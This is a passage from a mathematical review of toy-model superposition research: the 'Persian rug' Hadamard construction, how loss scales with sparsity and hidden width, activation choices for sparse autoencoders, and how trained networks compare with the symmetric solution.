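The paper prints a different formula for H, which uses the parity of the bitwise XOR of i and j. XOR has a 1 wherever the two numbers differ. The correct operation is the bitwise AND, which has a 1 wherever both numbers do. The number of 1s in i XOR j is even exactly when the numbers of 1s in i and j are both odd or both even. The printed formula therefore gives H_ij = s_i s_j, a matrix of rank one, where s_i is +1 if i has an even number of 1s and −1 otherwise. For every choice of S, R_ij would also equal s_i s_j, so the network would store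 a single number for all its features, and its interference variance would be v(n − 1). For the rug in the paper's first figure, with n = 256 and d = 40, that would be 255v, while the correct formula gives 5.4v. A network with so much interference could not have matched the trained ones, so the XOR must be a misprint.

### Where the woven pattern comes from

XOR does appear in the rug, but in R and not in H. The product H_ik H_kj is −1 to the power of the number of 1s that k shares with i, plus the number that it shares with j. A position where i and j both have a 1 contributes either 0 or 2 to this total, which doesn't affect the sign. Only positions where i and j differ matter, so H_ik H_kj = H_tk, where t = i XOR j. The overlap of two features is therefore

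R_ij = g(i XOR j), with g(t) = (1/d) Σ H_tk and the sum over k in S.

For a fixed i, i XOR j takes each value from 0 to n − 1 once as j runs through the features, so every row of R contains the same values g(0), …, g(n − 1) in a different order. All rows therefore have the same sum, sum of squares and ratio Λ. With a common bias, this makes the rug's statistical permutation symmetry exact across rows, even in a small network.

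The rug is also exactly symmetric under some permutations of the features. Relabelling every feature i as i XOR c, for a fixed number c, leaves all overlaps unchanged, because (i XOR c) XOR (j XOR c) = i XOR j. There are n such relabellings, a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁵⁰⁷ possible permutations when n = 256. Unlike symmetry under all permutations, this smaller symmetry is compatible with a useful network of rank d. The relabellings can still move any feature to the place of any other, so with a common bias every feature has exactly the same expected error, whether or not the interference is Gaussian.

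The carpet pattern follows from the same formula. If R is divided into four equal quadrants, the top left and bottom right contain the pairs whose labels have the same first binary digit, and the other two contain the pairs whose first digits differ. Diagonally opposite quadrants are therefore identical. The second digit divides each quadrant in the same way, and so on down to single entries. This produces blocks within blocks, and the first row determines the rest of the matrix. Choosing 40 columns out of 256 at random takes about 156 bits, which determine all 65,536 entries.

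The off-diagonal entries of each row add up to n/d − 1 if S contains column 0 and to −1 otherwise. The mean interference is p/2 times this sum, so at p = 0.01 and r = 0.1 it is 0.045 with column 0 and −0.005 without it. The common bias cancels the mean in both cases.

### Eight features in four dimensions

The case n = 8, d = 4 and S = {1, 2, 3, 4} is small enough to check by hand. The values g(0) to g(7) are 1, 0, 0, 0, ½, −½, −½, −½, and the full matrix R is as follows.

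| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | −½ | −½ | −½ |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| **4** | ½ | −½ | −½ | −½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **5** | −½ | ½ | −½ | −½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **6** | −½ | −½ | ½ | −½ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **7** | −½ | −½ | −½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

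For instance, g(5) comes from comparing 5 (101) with 1 (001), 2 (010), 3 (011) and 4 (100). The numbers of shared 1s are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the signs are −, +, −, −, and their average is −½.

The squared off-diagonal entries in each row add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, which equals n/d − 1. Features 0 to 3 are mutually perpendicular and span all four dimensions, and so do features 4 to 7. Every feature in one group overlaps every feature in the other by ½ or −½.

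Suppose that only feature 0 is active, with strength 0.8. Before the bias, output 0 receives 0.8, output 4 receives 0.4, outputs 5 to 7 receive −0.4, and the others receive nothing. The ReLU removes the negative values. A bias of −0.4 would also remove the false signal at output 4, but it would halve output 0. If feature 5 is also active, with strength 0.4, output 5 receives 0.4 from feature 5 and −0.4 from feature 0, which cancel. With so few features, the interference comes in large steps, so a Gaussian describes it poorly. In the rug with 256 features, the typical overlap is only about 0.15.

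### Choosing S

Any choice of S gives the minimum σ, but the Gaussian approximation depends on S because a poor choice concentrates the interference in a few large overlaps. In the example above, S = {0, 1, 2, 3} would give features 0 and 4 the same direction, so no decoder could tell them apart.

Cowsik and colleagues choose S at random and check the statistical symmetry numerically. A short calculation shows that a random S almost always works when n is large. For any t other than 0, g(t) is the average of d entries drawn without replacement from a row with equally many +1s and −1s. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). There are n − 1 such averages, so the probability that any of them exceeds ε is less than 2n exp(−dε²/2), which tends to zero at fixed r. For n = 8,192 and d = 819, all the overlaps are below 0.19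 with at least 99 per cent probability. Λ for a rug is at most the largest overlap divided by √(1/r − 1), so it also tends to zero.

Choosing S deliberately can make the largest overlap even smaller. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner needed a low-rank matrix with uniformly small overlaps for their theorem about the loss on very sparse data. They note that direct random constructions only reduce the overlaps to about √(log d/d), and they remove the logarithm with a construction from finite fields. Up to a relabelling of the features, their matrix is a Persian rug with a particular S. This identification is not in their paper, which does not mention the Persian rug.

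A finite field is a finite set of elements that we can add, subtract, multiply and divide. If the number of elements d is a power of two, we can write each element as a string of log₂ d bits and add elements with XOR. Such a field also has a function tr, likewise called the trace, that maps each element to 0 or 1 and satisfies tr(x + y) = tr(x) + tr(y) modulo 2.

The construction has n = d^m features for a chosen whole number m. The label of each feature is a list of m field elements a₀, …, a_(m−1), and each field element x has its own hidden dimension. The encoder's entry for that feature and that dimension is 1/√d times −1 to the power of

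tr(a₀x + a₁x³ + … + a_(m−1)x^(2m−1)).

The decoder is the transpose of the encoder. To show that this construction gives a rug, we write the feature's whole label as one string of log₂ n bits and hold x fixed. Multiplication by a fixed element and the trace both preserve addition, so the exponent is the sum modulo 2 of separate contributions from each bit of the label. It is therefore odd exactly when the label shares an odd number of 1s with some fixed bit string k(x). This is the rule for the entries of H, so the hidden dimension for x uses column k(x) of the Hadamard matrix, with the usual factor 1/√d. Different x give different strings, because the term a₀x alone distinguishes them. The d strings k(x) make up the set S.

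In suitable coordinates, k(x) consists of the bits of x, x³, x⁵ and so on up to x^(2m−1). The columns of this rug come from a curve over the finite field, rather than from anywhere in the Hadamard matrix as in a random rug.

The overlap of two different features is now the average of (−1)^tr(Q(x)) over all x, where Q is a nonzero polynomial that contains only odd powers and has degree at most 2m − 1. A theorem of André Weil limits the sum of these d signs to at most √d times the degree minus one. All overlaps are therefore at most

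(2m − 2)/√d

in absolute value. For m = 1, the bound is zero, since n = d and all features are perpendicular. For m = 2, there are d² features, and the bound 2/√d is about twice the smallest largest overlap that Welch's inequality permits. The case d = 8 gives 64 features. Each overlaps 28 others by exactly ½ or −½ and is perpendicular to the remaining 35. The squares add up to 28 × ¼ = 7, which is again n/d − 1.

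With n = d^m and m at least 2, r tends to zero as d grows, so this family lies outside the limit at fixed r. We can adapt it by setting m = 2 and restricting a₁ to a set of 2, 4, 8 or more field elements that is closed under addition. The labels are then shorter bit strings, the d strings k(x) remain distinct, and the result is a rug with r = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Its overlaps are a subset of the earlier ones, so none exceeds 2/√d. With d = 1,024 and n = 8,192, the largest overlap is at most 0.0625, compared with about 0.12 for a typical random S. Both rugs have interference variance 7v, and in both Λ tends to zero as n grows at fixed r, so their losses per feature have the same limit.

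## How the loss falls with sparsity and width

When a and b take their best values and σ takes its minimum, the loss per feature depends only on p and r. For rare features, Cowsik and colleagues find two regimes. If r is far below p, the loss stays near p/3, about what a network achieves by always outputting the mean. If r is far enough above p, the loss is of order p²/r, up to a factor that grows like log(1/p). Doubling the width then roughly halves the loss, and halving p divides it by about four. Halving p only halves the loss of the best linear network, (1 − r)v.

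### When the hidden layer is too narrow

As r goes to zero at fixed p, the minimum σ goes to infinity and the interference swamps every feature. Cowsik and colleagues insert the best a into the loss and obtain, in this limit,

L = p/3 − (p²/4) × (E[R])² / E[R²], with R = ReLU(ν + c).

The last fraction is at most 1, so the loss lies between v = p/3 − p²/4 and p/3. The best network reaches v by setting b to p/2 and a close to 0, so that it outputs the mean.

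A rough estimate, which is not in their paper, shows how wide the hidden layer must be before the loss falls. For an inactive feature, the interference exceeds σ√(2 log(1/p)) with probability below p. A signal above this level is therefore more likely to come from an active feature than from noise. The strongest features have strength 1, and they stand out only if this level is below 1. Since σ² is about p/(3r), that requires

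r > (2/3) p log(1/p).

At p = 0.01 the right-hand side is about 0.03.

So it isn't quite enough for r to be a large multiple of p. If the decoder can apply any function to the sum x + ν, the best choice is the average of x given the sum. Bounding the mean square of this average shows that the loss is below p/3 by at most p² exp(1/σ²)/(4(1 − p)). If r is a fixed multiple of p, then σ² tends to a constant and this reduction is of order p², which is negligible next to p/3 when p is small. Cowsik and colleagues state their second regime for r much larger than p. Their example, r = p^(1−ε) for some ε between 0 and 1, satisfies the stricter condition, because r/p grows faster than any power of log(1/p) as p shrinks.

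### The upper bound

To show that the loss falls to order p²/r, we only need to find one choice of a and b that achieves it. Cowsik and colleagues take a = 1 and a bias of −t, where the threshold t is a few times σ.

The off-loss is then at most (σ²/2) exp(−t²/2σ²). With t = σ√(2 log(1/p)), the exponential equals p, so the inactive features add at most pσ²/2 to the loss. The threshold has to grow with log(1/p) because there are about 1/p inactive features for every active one.

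For the on-loss, Cowsik and colleagues separate the cases where the ReLU cuts the feature off from those where it does not. A shorter argument gives the same order. The target is u = ReLU(u) and the output is ReLU(u + ν − t). Applying a ReLU to two numbers never increases the distance between them, so the error is at most |ν − t|, whose mean square is σ² + t². Adding the two parts gives

L ≤ pσ² (3/2 + 2 log(1/p)).

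Since σ² is about p/(3r) when p and r are small, this is of order (p²/r) log(1/p).

The same result is easier to interpret per active feature. If k = pn features are active on average, σ² is about k/(3d), so the squared error per active feature is at most of order (k/d) log(1/p). To keep the error constant, the width must therefore grow in proportion to the number of active features, times a logarithm. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a closely related bound. For random directions, no added noise, and one fixed set of k active features out of m, every feature's readout is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

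d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

Here the logarithm contains m because all m readouts must be accurate at once. The width d must be much larger if one fixed linear readout has to work for every possible set of k features. Vompa cites a result of Garg and colleagues that d must then grow almost as k². The symmetric solution doesn't need this larger width because it minimises an average over inputs, so it can fail on rare unfavourable combinations of features.

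### The lower bound

Cowsik and colleagues also prove that the loss cannot be much smaller than p²/r, even if another function f replaces the ReLU. Their argument considers only the active features and has four steps.

1. The off-loss is never negative, so L is at least p times the on-loss. (The appendix prints this as "L ≤ pL_on", but the argument needs ≥.)
2. Even with the best estimate, the average of u given the sum y = u + ν, the remaining squared error is the conditional variance of u given y.
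3. Given y, the strength u has a Gaussian distribution centred on y with standard deviation σ, cut off at 0 and 1. If y is at least σ away from both ends, u lies within σ of y with probability at least 0.68, and within that range its variance is a constant times σ².
4. For σ below 1/4, a constant fraction of active features have a sum y in this range.

The loss is therefore at least a constant times pσ², or p²/r. Cowsik and colleagues leave the constants unspecified, but working them out gives L ≥ 0.09 pσ². This bound is conservative, because as σ goes to zero, the conditional variance approaches σ² for almost all y, and the constant approaches 1.

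The bound also covers activations that select some outputs and set the rest to zero, such as top-k, which keeps only the k largest sums. Even with perfect selection, each remaining output is a function of one noisy sum. Setting an active feature to zero adds u² to the loss, which is more than an error of order σ² unless the feature is very weak.

### Can another activation do better?

The abstract of *The Persian Rug* claims that changing the activation in these ways "can at best improve the model's performance by a constant factor", but the proofs do not establish this. The upper bound for the ReLU exceeds the lower bound for all activations by a factor of log(1/p), and the body of the paper claims only that the two agree up to logarithmic factors. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that the logarithmic factor is real.

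Suppose σ is very small. A ReLU with threshold t lowers every active output by t. A slope a = 1 + δ restores part of the loss, leaving an error of about t − δu, apart from the noise. The strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, so the mean square of this error is

t² − tδ + δ²/3.

It is smallest at δ = 3t/2, where it equals t²/4. A threshold therefore costs a ReLU t²/4 per active feature even after the best rescaling. Writing τ = t/σ and adding the noise and the false signals from inactive features gives

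L/(pσ²) ≈ 1 + τ²/4 + ((1 − p)/p) g(τ), with g(τ) = (1 + τ²)Φ(−τ) − τφ(τ).

The best τ balances the last two terms.

| p | Best τ | L/(pσ²) for the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.4 | 6.3 |

As p falls, the ratio grows roughly as ½ log(1/p).

An activation that jumps at the threshold avoids this part of the loss. It outputs zero when the sum is below t and the sum itself, without subtracting t, when it is above. It still misses features weaker than t, which adds about t³/3 to the loss per active feature, but t³ is negligible compared with σ² when σ is small enough. The loss then approaches pσ², the smallest possible. So the abstract's claim is too strong if p can be arbitrarily small. At p = 1 per cent, the possible improvement for very small σ is a factor of about 2.5.

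The t²/4 loss also depends on the spread of feature strengths. If all active features had the same strength, rescaling could restore them exactly, and the ReLU would not need a jump.

In a network that compresses strongly, σ isn't very small. The next table gives the loss from the Gaussian formula at p = 0.01, using the minimum σ for each of two compression ratios. These figures are not from the paper either.

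| | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum σ | 0.173 | 0.058 |
| Best linear network | 0.00298 | 0.00165 |
| ReLU | 0.00100 | 0.000094 |
| Jump, with the best threshold and scale | 0.00101 | 0.000070 |
| Best function of the single sum | 0.00089 | 0.000062 |
| Best function, if the active features are known | 0.00020 | 0.000030 |

(The ReLU's loss at r = 0.1 is slightly higher than the 0.00097 given earlier, which used σ = 0.17.)

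The jump lowers the loss by a quarter at r = 0.5 but doesn't help at r = 0.1. Its best threshold there is about 0.55, which is high enough to keep out nearly all the interference, but more than half of the active features are weaker than that. No function of the single sum could lower the ReLU's loss by more than about 11 per cent at r = 0.1. The ReLU is in this sense close to optimal where the compression is strong, though for a different reason from the one in the abstract.

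### Errors in magnitude and errors in selection

Cowsik and colleagues apply their result to sparse autoencoders, the networks that interpretability researchers use to recover features from superposition. A sparse autoencoder receives the activations (internal numbers) of a language model. Its encoder, which does the same job as the toy model's decoder, is usually one linear map followed by a ReLU. It turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and the sparse autoencoder's decoder rebuilds the activations from that list.

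They think the dominant error is in the features' values. Gating (a separate test of whether a feature is active) and top-k selection only improve how well the model determines which features are active, so they expect these changes to gain at most a constant factor. They recommend new architectures for cases where precise values matter, such as when a researcher inserts a sparse autoencoder into a language model and wants the later layers to work as before.

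The loss formula supports this only in part. For a ReLU at p = 0.01 and very small σ, false signals from inactive features make up about 14 per cent of the loss. The other 86 per cent is error in the values of active features, but more than half of that comes from the threshold, which is needed only to silence inactive features. Because the ReLU uses the same threshold for selection and magnitude, a selection problem also causes errors in magnitude. A jump or a gate can remove the error caused by the threshold. Selection matters even more at r = 0.1, where giving the decoder the set of active features would lower its best loss from 0.00089 to 0.00020 (last two rows of the table). The inference is sound in the limit where σ is small even compared with the logarithmic factors, but not at every compression ratio.

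*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had already separated detecting a feature from measuring its strength. An appendix explains the problem in almost the same terms as the calculation above. A ReLU's threshold determines whether a feature fires and is also the point from which its strength is measured. In the appendix's example, the readout is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the feature is inactive, and has mean 2 and standard deviation ½ when it is active. A threshold of 1 excludes most of the noise, but a ReLU then measures active features from 1 instead of 0, and rescaling can't fully correct this. The example is untested, as the appendix notes. In experiments on the language model Pythia-2.8B, the gated version gave a better trade-off between sparsity and faithful reconstruction at every site tested.

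In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) replaced the ReLU with a jump activation called JumpReLU. The slope of a jump with respect to its threshold is no use for training, so they trained the threshold with an estimate of how the average loss changes with it. They compared sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features on activations from three layers of the model Gemma 2 9B. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed the activations more faithfully than gating and at least as well as top-k. The symmetric model predicts the near tie with top-k, because the k-th largest sum in a large symmetric network hardly varies between inputs, so top-k acts like a jump with a fixed threshold.

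These experiments don't measure the logarithm. Ordinary ReLU sparse autoencoders are also trained with a penalty on the size of their feature values, which shrinks the values further, and the toy model has no such penalty. Gating and JumpReLU remove both kinds of shrinkage, so the improvement comes from both changes.

### Decoding in several steps

The lower bound applies only to decoders that read each feature from a single sum, so it does not limit compressed sensing methods. *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Maleki and Montanari, 2009) gives an algorithm whose first step is almost the same as the toy model. For non-negative signals, the algorithm works as follows.

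1. Multiply the hidden vector by the transpose of the encoder, subtract a threshold and apply a ReLU. This is a tied-weight toy model with a = 1, and its output is the first estimate of x.
2. Encode the estimate and subtract the result from the hidden vector, which leaves a residual. Add a correction proportional to the previous residual.
3. Multiply the new residual by the transpose of the encoder, add the current estimate, subtract a smaller threshold and apply the ReLU again. Repeat from step 2.

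In the first step, the interference at one output comes from all the other active features, but in later steps it comes only from the errors in estimating them. If the first estimate is reasonably good, the interference is weaker in the second step, so the threshold can be lower and the next estimate is better.

The toy model's loss formula predicts whether this succeeds. For random Gaussian encoders, the interference variance in the next step is the current loss per feature divided by r. With a = 1 and small σ, that loss is σ²(p(1 + τ²) + (1 − p)g(τ)). The threshold costs τ² here, not τ²/4, because the algorithm does not rescale. The interference therefore shrinks in every step, towards zero, if some τ satisfies

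p(1 + τ²) + (1 − p)g(τ) < r.

This is a rearrangement of the formula that Donoho and colleagues give for the boundary of exact recovery. At r = 0.1, p can be at most about 0.024, and at p = 0.01, r must be at least about 0.052. The running example, p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, is well inside the region of exact recovery, yet the best decoder of single sums has a loss of 0.00089, or 27 per cent of v. For small r, the boundary is near r = 2p log(1/r), which is within a constant factor of the width where the one-step loss only begins to fall.

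Donoho and colleagues supported this prediction by simulating signals with 1,000 entries, and found the same boundary as for a slower method based on linear programming. Bayati and Montanari (2010), in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs*, then proved that the step-by-step prediction of the error is correct for independent Gaussian encoders in the limit of large systems. Without the correction in step 2, the interference stops behaving like fresh Gaussian noise after the first step, and the algorithm needs a wider hidden layer.

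More elaborate decoders also help when the hidden layer keeps less information. *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (2024) studies sparse Gaussian data compressed to one bit per hidden number. A shallow autoencoder trained by gradient descent reaches the same loss as it would if the data were not sparse. Adding a denoising function to the decoder provably lowers the loss, and a suitable decoder with several layers lowers it further.

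These results support Cowsik and colleagues' call for more powerful sparse autoencoders. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites a proof by O'Neill and colleagues that the usual linear-plus-ReLU encoder cannot achieve optimal sparse recovery, and reports that more expressive encoders recover the features better. Vompa proposes a sparse autoencoder that refines its estimate over several steps with learned step sizes, keeping only the largest values after each step.

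A better decoder is not enough, however, if the feature directions are wrong. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using synthetic data that combined features in ways not seen in training. An iterative decoder recovered the features almost perfectly when it was given the true directions. It did worse when it replaced the encoder of a sparse autoencoder and used the directions the autoencoder had learned. They conclude that learning the directions is the main bottleneck. This problem doesn't arise in the toy model, because training adjusts the encoder and decoder together and the true features are known.

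It is also unclear whether a language model uses features that only an iterative decoder can recover. The gated-autoencoder paper describes an argument that this is implausible because the model's layers take their inputs through simple linear maps, but it leaves the question open. Vompa replies that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can provably carry out iterative decoding across their layers. They could therefore pack features more densely than a one-step sparse autoencoder can recover, though this does not show that trained models do so.

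### The 2026 theorem for power activations

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's result for an activation that cubes its input is one case of a theorem about φ(t) = t^m, where m is an odd whole number. The theorem applies when the weights are tied, there is no bias, d is large, and there are more than d^m features. Each feature is active independently with probability p, and the strengths of active features follow a distribution that is symmetric about zero and has finite moments of every order.

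The theorem concerns the reduction in total loss compared with a network that always outputs zero. Up to constants that depend on m and the distribution of strengths, the largest possible reduction lies

- above min(pd^m, dp^(1/m)),
- below min(pd^m, d).

The upper limit of d also requires the distribution of strengths to be strongly log-concave. That is, the logarithm of its density must curve downwards everywhere at a rate between two positive constants, as it does for a Gaussian. Without superposition, the loss can fall by at most order pd, as for a linear network.

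The limit pd^m extends the argument for linear networks. The m-th power of a weighted sum of d hidden numbers is a linear combination of the d^m products of m of those numbers, so the network acts like a linear network with d^m hidden dimensions. Each dimension can reduce the loss by at most the variance of one feature, which is of order p. The limit d holds for every activation, and its proof covers even the best possible decoder of the whole hidden vector. Exact recovery reduces the loss by an amount proportional to the number of active features, so under these assumptions that number cannot exceed the order of d.

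For the lower bound, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner use the finite-field matrix described earlier. When p is at most d^(−m), they store d^m features. For larger p they store fewer, about dp^(1/m − 1), because more would interfere too much. Each stored feature reduces the loss by an amount of order p, so the total reduction for larger p is of order dp^(1/m).

When p is at most d^(−m), the two bounds agree and the theorem determines the loss up to a constant factor. For larger p, the bounds can be far apart. With m = 3, d = 100 and p = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the reduction is between 22 and 100, compared with 1 without superposition. The authors minimised the loss numerically for m = 3 and n = 6,000, with d = 10 and d = 15. For small p, the reduction was proportional to p, as the theorem requires. For larger p, the curves did not show which bound is closer to the truth. It is also unknown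 whether the limit d holds without strong log-concavity, and whether training finds solutions as structured as the finite-field matrix, though the authors think it unlikely that training does.

This theorem neither confirms nor contradicts the scaling for the ReLU. A power activation suppresses weak interference smoothly, without a threshold, so there is no bias to choose and no added loss of t²/4. The limits also differ, because r tends to zero as d grows when m is at least 3. Where the theorem's bounds agree, at most one of the d^m stored features is active on average, so the interference is usually zero or a single term rather than Gaussian.

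The two results are at least compatible. According to the ReLU formula, a network could represent on the order of d/(p log(1/p)) features with a small relative error and ignore the rest. The total loss would then fall by order d/log(1/p). For small p, this reduction is well above the dp^(1/m) guaranteed for power activations and below the limit d. The comparison is only suggestive, because the theorem requires strengths to be symmetric about zero, and strengths between 0 and 1 are not.

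## What trained networks learn

The loss formula holds for networks with statistical permutation symmetry, and the Persian rug shows that such networks exist, but training might not produce one. Gradient descent could instead produce weights that favour some features, or small groups of features with a few large overlaps. Cowsik and colleagues therefore trained networks of several sizes and measured how symmetric they were.

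### The 2024 training runs

The encoder and decoder were separate matrices, trained with Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. Every step used a new batch of 1,024 random inputs, so the networks could not memorise a training set. Training stopped when the average loss over the latest 100 batches was no lower than over the previous 100. The runs covered a grid of values of p and r at three network sizes, from n = 128 to n = 8,192.

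For each trained network, they computed four numbers:

- the variance of the diagonal entries of W,
- the variance of the biases,
- the variance, across rows, of the sum of squared off-diagonal entries,
- Λ, which is small if no small group of entries dominates any row.

All four generally fall as n grows. At n = 128, the diagonal entries vary considerably in some networks, mostly where p and r are both small. Cowsik and colleagues suspect that in a small network the interference differs by chance from output to output. The biases show a similar pattern, as expected from the formula b = ac in the derivation of the best diagonal, which makes a row's bias proportional to its diagonal entry. At n = 128, Λ is small only for networks trained at large p. At n = 8,192, it is small across the grid, and the sums of squares are nearly identical in all rows.

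Some of this trend would occur without any learning. Suppose W were a multiple of the projection onto a random d-dimensional subspace. Its diagonal entries would then have a relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) of about

√(2(1 − r)/(rn)),

which shrinks as n grows. The variance at n = 8,192 would be 64 times smaller than at n = 128. To find out whether training makes the features more equal than chance does, we need to compare the size of the spread with this formula, and one of the paper's examples allows that.

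The four measurements also leave out the mean of the interference, which depends on the plain sum of each row's off-diagonal entries. A row with an unusual sum has a different effective threshold unless its bias compensates. Cowsik and colleagues list equal means among the symmetries they observed but plot only the variances.

Chance differences cannot fully explain the corner of the grid where p and r are small. The narrow networks in which Guo and colleagues saw identical features split into two groups lie there too, and they are much larger, with n = 10,000. The biases split in the same way as the lengths of the feature directions, and the split remained after 30,000 training steps. As the width increased, the share of represented features rose continuously to 100 per cent. Guo and colleagues define the critical width as the smallest d at which the lengths form a single cluster, and they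 derive that it grows as pn log(1/p). The boundary is therefore near

r = p log(1/p),

up to a constant factor, which agrees with the earlier estimate of the width at which the loss starts to fall. The boundary doesn't depend on n, so the split should persist in the limit of many features.

If half of a network's diagonal entries were near 1 and half near 0, their variance would be about 0.25, which would be easy to see in the measurements of Cowsik and colleagues. Yet they report that the symmetry emerges everywhere on their grid. Perhaps few of the grid's points lie below the boundary. Guo and colleagues used tied weights, but that is unlikely to explain the difference, since separate decoder weights do not lower the minimum of σ.

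### One trained network in numbers

Cowsik and colleagues show part of W for a network with n = 512 and p = 0.045. The diagonal entries of W are 1.29 ± 0.01 and the network's biases are −0.18 ± 0.01 (ranges are one standard deviation). The off-diagonal entries are much smaller and scatter around zero like noise.

The relative spread of the diagonal is 0.8 per cent. For a random subspace with n = 512, the formula above gives 6 per cent at r = 0.5 and 2 per cent at r = 0.9. Training has therefore made the diagonal entries more equal than they would be for a random subspace.

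The two averages also allow a check of the theory. Dividing the bias by the diagonal gives a threshold of t = 0.18/1.29 ≈ 0.14. If we ignore the interference, the best diagonal for a ReLU with threshold t follows from the regression formula:

a = (2 + t) / (2(1 − t)).

For t = 0.14 this is 1.24, about 4 per cent below the observed value. Including interference lowers the prediction by a few per cent more, because a large slope also amplifies noise.

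The mean interference may account for much of the gap. If it is negative, it adds to the threshold without appearing in the bias. Elhage and colleagues point out that when a network has to drop one direction and its features are equally sparse and important, the best one to drop is the direction in which all features are equally active. A network that drops this direction has rows that sum to zero, so its mean interference is −p/2. In the example, that would raise the threshold to 0.16 and the noise-free prediction to 1.29. The match shouldn't be taken too literally, since interference would still reduce it. A sharper test would need the compression ratio of this network, which Cowsik and colleagues do not state. (The caption has "ratio n_s=512", which is the number of features.)

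### Trained networks, rugs and the linear baseline

In their main comparison, Cowsik and colleagues plot the loss against r for trained networks, Persian rugs and the best linear networks, at representative values of p. For the rugs, they optimised a and b numerically and left everything else as constructed. The trained and rug losses drop steeply at small r and stay below the linear loss until r is close to 1. In the abstract, they write that the rug's loss "precisely matches" that of the trained networks, while in the body of the paper they call the two "essentially the same" and do not quantify the difference.

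This agreement shows that training reaches the loss of the symmetric solution. Together with the measurements of the weights, it is good evidence that the three-number formula describes what these networks do. But it reveals little about the angles between their feature directions. Random encoders with a suitable decoder already come within 0.05 per cent of the least possible interference, so a trained network can match the rug's loss without any special arrangement of those directions.

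The agreement also doesn't rule out better weights. Each curve gives the loss of particular networks, and the true minimum could lie below both. Ruling this out would require a lower bound that holds for every W and b. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove bounds over all weights, but for power activations without a bias. The lower bound of Cowsik and colleagues assumes Gaussian interference with the same variance at every output, so it doesn't apply to networks that ignore some features or store them in pairs. Below the critical width of Guo and colleagues, ignoring some features gives a lower loss than treating them all alike.

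### The plateaus of 2022

Two years earlier, Elhage and colleagues had also trained networks on equally important, equally sparse features, and the learned weights were far from random. Their tied-weight networks had n = 400 and d = 30, so r = 0.075. They started with fully dense inputs, made the features progressively sparser, and tracked the number of dimensions per represented feature. They estimated the number of represented features by adding up the squared lengths of all feature directions, because a represented feature has a length near 1 and an ignored one has a length near 0.

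The number of dimensions per feature fell as the features became sparser, with plateaus at 1 and ½. On the plateau at ½, which covered a wide range of sparsity, the features formed antipodal pairs.

For a closer look, they gave each feature its own dimensionality D_i, the squared length of its direction w_i divided by the sum of the squared projections of all feature directions onto it:

D_i = |w_i|² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²,

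where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1 and j runs over all features, including i. The values clustered at simple fractions, each belonging to a small geometric figure.

| Dimensionality | Figure | Features | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¾ | Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 |
| ⅔ | Triangle | 3 | 2 |
| ½ | Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 |
| ⅖ | Pentagon | 5 | 2 |
| ⅜ | Square antiprism | 8 | 3 |

A network consists of many such figures in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so features in different figures do not interfere at all.

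With tied weights, the dimensionality of feature i is D_i = 1/(1 + σ_i²/v), where σ_i² is the interference variance at output i. In the symmetric solution, σ² = v(1/r − 1), so every feature has D_i = r. If the 2022 networks had been symmetric, every feature would have had dimensionality 0.075. Instead, a feature in an antipodal pair has an interference variance of only v, all from one other feature. Its row has Λ = 1, the largest possible value, so the Gaussian approximation fails completely.

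### Why the two experiments differ

The 2022 networks did not represent most of their features. With 30 dimensions, antipodal pairs have room for only 60 of the 400 features, which leaves 340 unrepresented. Elhage and colleagues also found that n hardly matters as long as it is much larger than d. This is natural if the additional features are not represented, since each one would add interference if it were. The estimate of Guo and colleagues is consistent with this. For n = 400 and d = 30, it puts the boundary of full representation near p = 0.02, again up to a constant factor, and at larger p the network should leave some features out.

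That explains the number of stored features but not their arrangement in pairs. Elhage and colleagues explain the pairs by first considering inputs with a single active feature. For these inputs, the ReLU removes negative interference, but positive interference produces a false signal unless a negative bias removes it. When several features are active, negative interference can weaken an active output. Storing features in small groups that are perpendicular to one another makes this rare.

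A standard fact of geometry explains why ½ is so persistent. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can have no positive overlap with each other, and d perpendicular antipodal pairs reach this maximum. A network that stores more than two features per dimension must therefore have some positive interference, which produces false signals.

The greater size of the 2024 networks probably does not fully explain the difference. Separate pairs do not interfere, so a network with twice as many dimensions can hold twice as many pairs at the same loss per stored feature. Elhage and colleagues observed that doubling d doubles the number of learned features. Whether pairs or a symmetric arrangement has the lower loss depends mainly on p and r, but size could still affect which one training produces.

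Tied weights alone are not the reason either, because the wide networks of Guo and colleagues also had tied weights, yet treated all features nearly alike. These networks had far more dimensions than the 2022 ones, and although their data was very sparse, about 50 features were active at once. The sparsity of the data relative to the width probably matters most. A direct test would keep p and r at the values of a 2022 plateau and increase both n and d a hundredfold. If the dimensionalities stayed at simple fractions, training would not generally lead to the symmetric solution in the limit of many features.

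Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the geometry of the plateaus was at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

### Frustration and the random look of the weights

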